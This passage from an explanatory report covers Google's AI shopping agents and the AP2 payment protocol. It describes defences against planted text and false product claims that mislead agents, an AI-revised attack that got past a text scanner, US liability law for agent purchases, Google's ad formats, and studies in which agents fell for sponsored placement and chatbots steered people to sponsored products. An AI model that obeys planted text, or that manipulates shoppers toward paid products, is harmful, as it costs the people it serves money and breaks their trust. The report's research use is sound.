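Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, an addition to AP2 that checks the agent's decision in three ways. First, the wallet takes the shopper's identity from the login, so the agent can no longer specify whose payment methods to request. Second, fixed code compares the cart with the listing the agent saw, and rejects added items, changed prices and different payees. Third, if the shopper set no budget and the agent chose the more expensive of two suitable products, the software asks the shopper to confirm.

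In testing, the first two checks blocked the instruction attacks with no false alarms. But they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false facts, because each contained a real product at its listed price. The third check flagged all 68.

The third check also interrupts legitimate purchases. In 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right one, it interrupted all 16 shoppers who had not set a budget and none of the eight who had. Louck and colleagues conclude that setting a budget removes the interruptions and keeps the protection. But the check treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so it would apparently allow the $115 shoes for someone with a $120 budget. It also does not interrupt when the attacker's product is the cheapest, even if it is junk.

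A-VIP's backup, a scanner that filters suspicious text, did much worse. It raised false alarms on 12% of a varied set of harmless examples. When an AI model used the scanner's verdicts to revise its instructions for altering carts, the revised instructions got past the scanner 79% of the time.

### Human approval and Google's safeguards

When Gemini's Tasks feature asks for approval, a careful shopper would probably notice the wrong product, an extra item or a surprising total. But a shopper shown $115 shoes at their normal price has no reason to suspect that the agent rejected a $90 pair because of a false claim.

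AP2 does not require the agent to explain its choice of product. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on the design of online fashion shops, points out that the protocol does not specify what evidence a person needs before approving an agent's purchase. The approval screen could show the cheapest suitable product the agent rejected, why the agent rejected it, and where that reason came from. Even then, people who approve many routine orders may stop reading the details.

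The spending cap and payment tokens in Tasks limit how much an attacker can take, but they don't make the agent choose well. A list of acceptable products may have no effect in Tasks, because ordinary websites generally don't check AP2's shopping limits. Google does not appear to have published figures on how often Tasks resists planted text.

Google accepted the September research's report about looking up other people's payment methods as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. When the paper came out, the fix was blocked by another problem, and the reports about false facts were still under review.

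### What a live test would have to measure

Now that Tasks makes purchases through AP2, researchers could test a live service. With permission from Google and some shops, they could give the agent the same requests with and without planted text and count how many completed purchases changed. They should also record which limit stopped each failed attack and whether shoppers approved the bad purchases that got through.

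The test would need to be much larger than the ones so far. If none of 12 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be above 20%, but if none of 300 did, it would probably be below 1%.

Researchers also need to know how often shoppers' agents come across planted text, which none of these studies measured. If agents came across it in one purchase in 1,000 and half of those attacks succeeded, one purchase in 2,000 would go wrong. Google and the card networks could help by publishing how often shoppers dispute or return agents' purchases, compared with ordinary purchases of similar goods. Those figures wouldn't include shoppers who paid $25 too much for shoes and never found out, so researchers would have to check a sample of purchases against the offers the agent turned down.

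## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

US law protects shoppers well against thieves and fairly well against shops that don't deliver. It does little for a shopper who gave an agent permission to buy and then disliked its choice.

Take the earlier example of an agent that may buy one pair of running shoes for up to $120. Its owner could lose money in four ways:

- Theft: a thief takes control of the agent and orders a $600 phone.
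- Overstepping: the agent pays $180 for the shoes.
- Unwanted purchase: the agent pays $115 for a pair that meets every limit, but the shopper wanted something else.
- Non-delivery: the shop charges $118 and never sends the shoes.

| | Debit card or bank account | Credit card | The shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Bank refunds most or all of it if the shopper reports it promptly | Shopper owes at most $50 | Rarely involved in the refund |
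| Overstepping | Disputed, and the shopper may bear the full amount | Disputed, and depends partly on whether the agent appeared to have permission | May accept a return |
| Unwanted purchase | Probably no right to a refund from the bank | Probably no right to a refund from the card issuer | Its return policy is usually the only remedy |
| Non-delivery | No specific federal right, but card-network rules usually help | Federal right to dispute the charge | Owes a refund if it cannot ship |

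### What US law covers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover debit cards and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. A shopper who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the cap is $500. Someone who still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

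The Truth in Lending Act caps a shopper's loss on a stolen credit card at $50, and Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies usually eliminate even that.

A credit card is safer than a debit card if the goods never arrive. The shopper can dispute the charge in writing within 60 days of the statement and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent for undelivered goods, so a debit card user relies on a chargeback, in which the bank reclaims the payment from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. A Federal Trade Commission rule also requires online shops to ship on time, or within 30 days if they gave no date, and to refund the buyer if they miss that deadline and the buyer doesn't agree to wait. All of this applies whether a person or an agent placed the order.

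No federal law gives shoppers a general right to return an online purchase just because they don't want it. If the shoe shop accepts returns but charges $9 for shipping, the agent's mistake costs the shopper $9. If the shoes were a final sale, the mistake costs $115, less whatever the shopper can get by reselling them.

### Why "authorized" is the disputed word

Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person a card, password or other means of access, the person's payments count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

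Under the official commentary on the rule, a consumer is fully liable when a relative or coworker spends more than the consumer allowed. If an AI agent counts as that kind of helper, the shopper pays the whole $180.

The shopper could reply that software is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. But that argument might help the bank, which could then say that the agent is only a tool and the shopper used it to make the payment.

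A better argument is that the shopper never gave anyone the means to spend $180. The shopper doesn't hand over the card number, and the payment token works for only one purchase of up to $120. The bank could answer that arranging for the agent to get the token is much the same as handing over the card number. Nobody seems to have tested either argument in court.

For credit cards, the test includes apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's behavior made it reasonable to think the user had permission. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama case, Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held Martin liable. A shopper with a signed mandate has a better case than Martin, because under AP2 a payment company receives the limit and has to check it before the payment goes through.

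Theft can lead to the same dispute. A thief who steals a shopper's card details has no authority to use them. But when planted text tricks an agent into ordering the phone, the order comes from software the shopper authorized to make purchases. The shopper would call this fraud, while the bank could call it a mistake by the shopper's agent.

An unwanted purchase is even harder for the shopper to dispute, because the agent had authority to buy shoes for $115 and did so. Credit card users can also dispute goods they did not accept or the shop did not deliver as agreed, but here the shop sent what the agent ordered.

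Lawyers who advise banks see risks for both banks and consumers. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. According to Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots*, a white paper by the trade group Consumer Bankers Association and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that the limits on consumers' liability may not cover an agent's mistakes, which could leave consumers to pay for them. Backbase, a banking software company that interviewed one of the white paper's authors, attributes the problem to a rule written on the assumption that a human authorizes every transaction.

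### What banks tell their customers

Several large US banks have tried to make customers pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. TechCrunch reported on 18 November 2026 that more banks were telling customers they use AI agents at their own risk. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America did so first, followed by Citi, PNC and Citizens, according to an article on the South Korean site Wikitree (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). According to the same article, Citi's customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

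Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) treats an agent's instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" from the customer, so an unwanted purchase counts as authorized. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether the agent had permission.

Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

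Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human delegates. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers accept responsibility for all actions a delegate takes with their account, "including those you did not want or intend". The bank can therefore say that it is treating software like any other delegate. But a customer usually knows a human delegate and can ask what happened, or sue, while an agent's maker may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms.

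These terms matter less to Google's shoppers than the headlines suggest. They mainly concern agents that sign in to a bank's website or app, and Citi's agreement covers transfers, not card purchases. Universal Cart and Gemini's Tasks feature pay shops with a token and don't need to sign in to the bank. Still, the terms show how a bank might argue about a card payment.

The law also limits these terms. Wells Fargo's rule for human delegates applies "unless prohibited by applicable law". *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the bank told customers they could be responsible for an agent's activity, subject to consumer protections. Customers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Under Regulation E, a bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorized payment, whatever its contract says about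 agents.

A bank cannot raise the $50 cap on unauthorized payments by contract, but it tries to avoid the cap altogether by calling the agent's payments authorized. I expect a court to look at what the customer really allowed, since the legal test is actual authority, though the rule about relatives and coworkers would still help the bank.

Banks have practical reasons to be cautious about agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted agents were getting into customers' accounts. Bank of America wanted to limit agents' access to deposits until it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorize, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Albu also noted a commercial worry that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

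### How regulators have responded

In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies are unfair to customers, but no decision is known yet. Their review could matter more than a single lawsuit because a regulator can challenge the terms for every customer at once.

Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general asked Congress to address it. In June, US Representative Bill Foster had asked whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

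Consumer groups have so far said more about agents than about the banks' new terms, but the terms fit the Consumer Federation of America's complaint that agents get more access and less responsibility.

A coalition of global banks also warned in September that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks have a financial interest too, since they would rather someone else paid for agents' mistakes.

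### Card networks and Google

Visa and Mastercard announced payment programs for agents in 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both use payment tokens, and Visa said it would use information about the shopper's instructions to enforce limits and help with disputes. It is unclear whether either network has changed its dispute categories for agents.

The existing categories fit two of the four problems well, since a bank can file a chargeback for fraud after a theft or for goods that never arrived. Online shops usually bear the cost of fraud, but the shopper's bank generally bears it if the bank confirmed the cardholder's identity through 3-D Secure. A shopper who calls an unwanted purchase fraud to get a refund would be making a false claim, and the shop might lose both the shoes and the money.

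"Could the agent hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy?" asked Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase. He said it was not clear who would have to fix such a purchase, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

American Express has gone further. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to purchases by AI agents. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can promise refunds directly, while Visa and Mastercard work through thousands of banks. The value of the promise depends on whether it covers purchases in which the agent obeyed its limits but misunderstood the shopper.

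Google leaves refunds to the shop and the card issuer, and has made no known promise to repay shoppers for its agent's mistakes.

For now, Google's approval step avoids much of the legal uncertainty, but mostly leaves the shopper to bear the loss. Someone who approves the wrong shoes has authorized the purchase in the ordinary sense, even if the agent recommended them for a bad reason. The agent would overstep its authority mainly if it ignored the approval step or charged more than the screen showed.

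The brokerage Robinhood offers an example of how liability might work when agents act with less supervision. Its customers can give an agent a separate account with hard spending limits and a button to shut it off. They also assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

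Shoppers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. The shop must refund the price and its standard delivery charge, but the buyer may have to pay the return postage.

It would not cover some things an agent might buy, such as custom-made goods, fresh food, and tickets for a concert on a set date. The concert tickets are close to one of Google's own examples.

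Under UK and EU payment law, a bank's record that someone used a customer's card is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorized the payment. How a court would treat a signed mandate is less certain, because a mandate is evidence of permission as well as use.

### What an AP2 record would change

AP2 does not determine who pays when a payment is disputed. In the US, the bank must prove that the customer authorized the payment, and AP2's signed record could help it do so, sometimes against the shopper's claim.

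After a theft, a missing or invalid mandate would support the shopper's claim, because a thief with only the card number could not produce the right signature. But if planted text fooled the agent and the purchase stayed within the mandate, the record would look normal, and the shopper would need other evidence of the attack.

AP2 would help most when an agent oversteps its limits. If a shopper set a $120 limit and the agent spent $180, the record would show both amounts, and the credential provider should have refused to issue the token. The shopper could then point to the provider's failure instead of arguing about what they told the agent.

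If an agent buys something the shopper didn't want, the record would probably hurt the shopper's case, because it would prove that the agent stayed within limits the shopper had approved. The record leaves out the shopper's conversation with the agent, so anyone who lets an agent buy unattended should save that conversation.

The record would add little if an order never arrived, because the order confirmation already shows what the shop agreed to send and AP2 does not track parcels.

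### What would settle an unwanted purchase

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, could add AI agents to its commentary alongside the relative and the coworker. It would have to say whether a shopper's permission covers any purchase within the limits or only one that matches the request. The bureau could do the same for credit cards in Regulation Z, the rule under the Truth in Lending Act. The shopper would bear the loss under the broader reading, while the narrower one would require the bank to refund at least some unwanted purchases, provided the bureau also made clear that the exception for helpers does not apply.

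A court could also decide who pays. Lawyers expect cases, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, but a ruling may take years. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $115 pair of shoes, and Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions.

Making the bank pay would also be a little odd, since it sees a $115 charge and cannot know that the shopper wanted different shoes. The company behind the agent can more easily prevent the mistake. Digital Transactions (2026) reported on a survey of fraud and risk leaders by the security company Darwinium, in which 39% said the AI provider should be responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong, while 20% chose the customer, 14% the shop and 11% the bank. The respondents' own employers might have to pay if the AI provider does not.

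Card networks could put that view into practice without waiting for Congress. They could create a dispute category for agents' mistakes, let the bank refund the shopper, and require the agent's company to cover the cost as a condition of receiving payment tokens. When a shopper complained, the company would have to hand over the agent's conversation with the shopper, and someone would have to judge, for example, whether the pair that arrived matched a request for "good running shoes."

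## How Google sells advertising inside agentic shopping

On 20 May 2026, the day after it announced Universal Cart, Google held Google Marketing Live, its annual event for advertisers. There it explained how companies could pay to reach people looking for products in its AI services. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced four kinds of ad and expanded a fifth, Direct Offers. Google also said that shoppers would soon be able to buy directly from some YouTube ads.

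| Format | What the shopper sees | What triggers it | How the advertiser probably pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Offers | A discount or bundle in an AI Mode answer, sometimes with a button to buy | A shopper exploring options in AI Mode | Per click, plus the cost of the discount |
| Shopping ads on YouTube | Products that the viewer can buy on the spot | Google's prediction that the viewer will be interested | Per click or per view |
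| Conversational Discovery ads | An ad written to answer the shopper's question | A specific question in AI Mode | Per click |
| Highlighted Answers | A paid entry in a list of recommendations | A request that leads AI Mode to make a list | Per click |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | Products with a custom explanation | A product search on Google | Per click |
| Business Agent for Leads | An ad with a "Chat" button | A search about an important decision | Per click |

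Google gave no prices for any of these, so the last column is an inference from how its ads normally work. It told advertisers to prepare by using Performance Max and AI Max, existing products in which Google's software decides much of where an ad appears. Advertisers who buy search and shopping ads this way generally pay only when someone clicks, and an auction sets the price.

### From an offer to a purchase

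Direct Offers began as a pilot in January, with brands such as Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. In May, Google said brands would be able to upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, and limit how Google uses them. Gemini would then build a deal for each search. For example, a shoe company might allow up to 15% off shoes and socks bought together, and Gemini could offer that bundle to someone training for a first race.

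Shops that use UCP can add checkout to a Direct Offer, so a shopper can go from a question to a payment without visiting the shop's website. In the keynote, Google showed a Direct Offer with a "buy with one-time code" button, according to PPC Land (2026). Search Engine Land (2026) reported that Direct Offers was still a pilot for US advertisers. Such an offer could amount to a personal price, depending on how Google decides who sees it.

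The YouTube ads run in Demand Gen, a type of campaign meant to interest people in products before they search, and use the shop's product list. AdExchanger pointed out that a viewer could buy while the video is still playing. In September, Southern reported a limited test of YouTube ads alongside the new cart transfer tools, but Google has not announced a general launch of the checkout on YouTube.

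In Google's example of a Conversational Discovery ad, someone wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest without much upkeep, and Gemini writes an ad highlighting the product features that fit that request. When AI Mode recommends several things, such as language apps for a trip, a Highlighted Answer puts an advertiser's app on the list. Business Agent for Leads is less relevant to the cart because it collects inquiries rather than orders. For example, a student can ask questions inside a university's ad, and the software answers from the university's website.

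Google claimed that AI Mode helps people, citing a survey in which 75% of respondents reported faster, more confident decisions. Google commissioned the survey, and all 13,189 respondents already used its AI search features for shopping. The result is weak evidence about other shoppers, and it doesn't show whether the ads help anyone.

### How Google labels paid items

Google promised to mark the two new AI Mode formats "Sponsored." *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode to 10 more countries and began showing them on follow-up questions in the US, again promising clear labels.

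The label matters most for Highlighted Answers, because the paid entry appears among unpaid recommendations. A shopper who reads quickly could take them all as Gemini's advice.

Both AI Mode formats also contain what Google calls an "independent AI explainer." Gemini gathers information about the product and presents it beside the advertiser's material. This text may be independent of the advertiser, but it comes from Google, which earns money when the shopper clicks. Google says the explanation in its AI-powered Shopping ads highlights why the advertiser's product may be the right choice, which makes it a sales pitch even if every statement in it is true.

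Paid listings can be hard to identify. Rijo described a Search page on which six discounted phone cases carried a "15% OFF" badge and none carried a sponsored label. They may well have been free listings, which Google also shows. Google has not said whether a product that a shopper adds from an ad keeps its label in the cart. If it doesn't, a shopper who returns to the cart later could not tell which saved products came from ads.

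Google can also use more personal information to choose these ads. An update to its privacy policy lets Google use information from Gmail, Photos and Drive to shape ads in AI Mode if the user has connected those apps (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). That seems to answer Senator Warren's question about email, at least for ads in AI Mode and people who connect Gmail.

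### Merchant tools and pay-later loans

Google also announced tools for shops that want to appear more often in its AI answers, paid or unpaid:

- AI performance insights compares how often a brand shows up in Google's AI services with how often similar brands do.
- Conversational attributes are extra product details that a shop can give Google. Google introduced them in January with examples such as answers to common questions, compatible accessories and substitutes.
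- Ask Advisor is an AI assistant that gives shops advice and completes tasks for them. It works across Google's advertising and analytics products, and Google said it would soon come to Merchant Center.

The attributes could help shoppers as well as shops, because an AI model that has a list of compatible accessories is less likely to guess which ones fit. Google has a conflict of interest with Ask Advisor, which advises shops about campaigns that Google sells.

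Google said Google Pay would include loans from Affirm and Klarna. These companies pay the shop up front and the shopper repays them, usually in installments. Such loans can persuade people to make a purchase they would otherwise put off, which makes an ad more valuable to the shop. But the lender usually charges the shop a fee, and charges the shopper interest on some loans. The loans may not be available in the UCP checkout yet. Google tells shops on its help page that the checkout currently uses card numbers saved in Google Wallet and may accept other payment methods later.

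### What Google gains or loses when the sale happens in its cart

Google gets paid when someone clicks on an ad, whether or not that person buys anything. Moving the checkout into its own cart therefore changes Google's revenue mainly by changing how much shops will pay for a click.

Search Engine Journal gave the example of a shop that spends $30 on Google ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. The shop can afford this if it sells the customer other things, but perhaps not if the customer checks out on Google and the shop can't suggest extras or advertise to them later.

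An invented example shows what this could mean for Google. Suppose the shop earns $20 on the $50 product before advertising. It pays $0.90 per click and 3% of clicks lead to a sale, so it spends $30 on ads per sale. Extra items and later orders bring in another $15 per customer if the sale happens on the shop's site, but only $5 if it happens at Google.

| | Shop's site | Google, same share of sales | Google, more sales |
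| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit per customer before ads | $35 | $25 | $25 |
| Clicks that lead to a sale | 3% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Most the shop can pay per click without a loss | $1.05 | $0.75 | $1.05 |

In the second column, the shop loses money at $0.90 a click, so it would bid less or stop advertising, and Google would earn less. An easier checkout could make up for this, but only if the share of clicks that lead to a sale rose by 40%, to 4.2%. Google says its checkout may reduce abandoned purchases, but it has published no figures showing whether the effect is this large.

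Google could also lose some repeat ad clicks because of the cart. Someone comparing kettles for a week might click on ads for the same kettle three times, and the shop would pay each time. A shopper who has saved the kettle can go back to the cart without clicking another ad.

Google learns more about what people buy when they use its own checkout, because it sees the order directly. With an ordinary ad, it usually depends on the shop to report the sale. Google keeps standard order data until the user asks it to delete the data, according to its FAQ for shops. This data could help it show ads to likely buyers, and shops would pay more for those clicks. But Google has not documented how it counts a sale that begins with an ad click and ends on its own page, as Rijo noted. Shops need that count to decide how much to bid.

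Google also has a defensive reason to keep shoppers. According to internal notes in an exhibit published by the US Department of Justice, one participant thought it would be best if people kept using Search and worst if they left for ChatGPT, so Google should support a move to Gemini. By that reasoning, a cart that earned little could still be worth running if it kept people from shopping elsewhere.

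### Whether Google takes a share of the sale

Google has not announced any fee or commission on purchases in the cart, and its help page and FAQ for shops mention none. This is fairly good evidence, though not a promise, that most shops pay nothing beyond what they already pay their own payment processors. Search Engine Journal noted in January that Google had given no details of its fee structure, and Rijo found nothing in the October launch post about what shops pay. Large retailers may also have private agreements.

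Google's earlier program, Google Shopping Actions, also had a "universal cart" and charged an average commission of about 12% on each sale, according to Sellbrite's *How Much Does It Cost to Use Google Shopping Actions?*. In July 2020, Google said it would stop charging commission on its Buy on Google checkout. Bill Ready, then Google's head of commerce, said the change would lower shops' costs, according to MediaPost's *Buy On Google Pulls Commission Fees Paid By Merchants*.

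For one of the phone cases Rijo described, a promo code cut the price from $70 to $59.50 inside Google's product panel, which had a "Buy now" button. A 12% commission on that sale would be $7.14. Without a commission, Google earns nothing directly if the shopper found the case through a free listing.

Google also says in its FAQ that offering its checkout does not affect how it ranks a shop's products. A shop that wants more prominence therefore still has to improve its listings or buy ads, which are how Google makes its money.

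### Reminding people about what they left behind

Retargeting means showing ads to people who looked at something and didn't buy it. When a shopper leaves boots in the cart on a shop's website, the shop can record this and pay for ads that show the same boots on other sites. If it has the shopper's email address, it may also send a reminder.

Universal Cart moves that information to Google. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) described changes to both ad targeting and where the data sits. What the shop can do depends on how far the shopper gets:

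- If the shopper only saves the boots in Google's cart, the shop doesn't know and can't follow up.
- If the shopper starts Google's checkout and gives up, the shop has received the product numbers and a rough location, which is probably too little to identify anyone.
- If the shopper transfers the cart and then leaves the shop's site, the shop can retarget them as usual.
- If the shopper buys through Google, the shop has the customer's details and may advertise to them, subject to privacy rules and consent. Google plans to let buyers opt in to marketing at checkout but has not said when.

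Google's own alerts replace some of the lost reminders. If the shop cuts the price of the boots, Google can notify the shopper without the shop paying for an ad. But the shop can't choose the wording or timing, and it gives up some profit to trigger the alert. A shop that could have won the shopper back by reminding them about the boots at full price is worse off.

Google itself could sell access to these shoppers, even to a rival bootmaker, but it has not announced a way for advertisers to target people by the contents of their carts.

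### Ads in the Gemini app

The Gemini app had no ads as of early December 2026, but Google is preparing for them. A year earlier, Dan Taylor, its vice president of global ads, denied a report that ads were coming and said there were "no current plans" for any, according to PPC Land. By April 2026, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, was open to the idea and suggested that ad formats that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini.

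On 1 December, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The software would combine clues from several messages to work out when someone might want to buy something, then match that person with advertisers' offers. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that the listing also called for paid content to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the job title changed from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization," but the description stayed the same.

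The job listing does not establish a launch date, and Google has not said whether paying subscribers would see ads. Still, Google has a strong incentive to sell ads in the Gemini app. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app has more than 1 billion monthly users. The Justice Department's exhibit also records that "Vidhya," presumably Vidhya Srinivasan, wanted to start earning money from ads in Gemini as soon as possible.

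For now, a shopper can avoid ads while talking to Gemini but still have advertised products in their cart, because the cart also holds items they added from Search.

### When software does the browsing

All these formats depend on a person seeing the ad. An agent that buys shoes by itself doesn't linger over a video or add socks on impulse. Pauwels told Marketplace that agents are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are." Black expected ads aimed at agents to be less emotional and more transactional, with advertisers perhaps bidding to offer the lowest price. Direct Offers is already close, since brands compete partly on the discounts they allow.

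Pauwels may overrate the software, given how often false product claims misled Google's models in the September tests. Agents may still accept bad arguments even if they ignore attractive photographs. Researchers have also directly tested whether agents favor sponsored products.

Lipsman replies that most people still complete the purchase themselves, so a shop's ads may reach fewer people, but those people may be readier to buy. Adobe's early figures for Thanksgiving fit this view. Visits to retail sites from AI services were more than 150% higher than a year earlier, and such visits normally bring a person to the shop. The growth rate doesn't show what share of all visits came from AI services.

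The reply also suits Google's current products. In Universal Cart, the shopper sees the products and chooses one, so an ad can work much as it always has. Ads are harder to fit into Gemini's Tasks feature, where the shopper approves the purchase but may see only the product the agent picked. An advertiser would have to influence the agent's choice, and Google has not said whether it will sell that influence. Google plans to bring agents to Search next and to work out afterward how to make money from them.

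## How well AI agents choose for the shopper

The best agents in recent tests nearly always buy the right product when a shop presents its goods neutrally. They do much worse when the shop promotes other products, even if every statement on its pages is true. No known test measures how often Google's agent buys the right product.

### Two experiments from 2025

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or fitness watches, and the model had to pick one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels so they could measure the effect of each separately.

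The table shows what happens to a product the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows for position and price follow from the study's published estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
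| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The models were more likely to choose products the shop endorsed and slightly less likely to choose products labeled as ads. But an ad usually also gets a better position on the page, which could raise a product's chance of being chosen far more than the label lowered it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain data list, which is roughly what an agent gets through UCP.

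The models also sometimes missed lower prices. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating, and the restaurants' agents would reply with offers. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The researchers scored each purchase by what a satisfied request was worth to the customer, minus the price.

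GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

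Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant in such a market might gain more from replying quickly than from charging less.

### Sponsored placement and newer models

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine imitation marketplaces, using 52 shopping requests that each had exactly one best product. In a neutral version of the marketplaces, agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time. They bought it only 17.3% of the time in a version that promoted other products through eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored slots, slanted rankings and costs that appear late.

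GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its success rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at low reasoning effort. In the general store, it made no mistakes without the sales techniques, but sponsored placement alone cut its success rate to 63.3%, slanted rankings to 75.0% and late costs to 83.3%.

In one experiment, researchers took an inferior product that agents had looked at in 45 of 60 sessions but never bought, and moved it to a sponsored slot. Agents then looked at it in all 60 sessions and bought it in 48. The slot therefore did more than get the product noticed, since agents had already looked at it in most sessions before the move.

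With all eight techniques in use in the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% at low reasoning effort to 90.0% at high effort. But in a store with 2,112 products, its success rate at high effort fell from 90.0% in the store's neutral version to zero in 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results.

A stricter procedure raised the agent's success rate in the large store from zero to 80.0%. The agent wrote down the shopper's requirements before browsing and could use a tool to check its evidence before paying. Similar advice given only as instructions raised the rate to 13.3%. But the procedure more than doubled the running time, so a company that offers a free agent might be reluctant to use it.

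CAVEAT is a stress test, and its figures probably overstate how often agents fail in ordinary shops. Real shops sometimes promote the best product, but CAVEAT's marketplace never did, so following an ad there was always a mistake.

### Which older findings still hold

Newer models still tend to favor options in prominent positions and to settle early. In 2025, agents settled early by accepting the first offer, and in 2026 by stopping at the first page. Instructions alone still don't fix either problem.

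The strongest models, at least, now make fewer simple comparison errors. Long lists are also less of a problem in a neutral shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol found the best of 2,112 products nine times out of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort succeeded about half the time against the sales techniques in the general store, while GPT-5 and older models almost never did.

It is unclear whether newer models still distrust the word "Sponsored," because CAVEAT's main results don't separate the label from the better position.

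### When the assistant does the promoting

In these tests, the shop steered the choice, but the company that runs the assistant could do so too. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, told chatbots that they worked for a travel site with airline sponsors. The chatbots could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, which is an easy defense for shoppers who know about it.

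Chatbots can also persuade people to choose sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which one book in five was sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels added, 55.5% did, a drop that could have been due to chance. The five models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, had similar effects.

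Google has promised to label ads in AI Mode, but labels may not protect shoppers much if the AI's own answers promote products. Google is not known to give Gemini instructions like those in the experiment.

### Brands and sales copy

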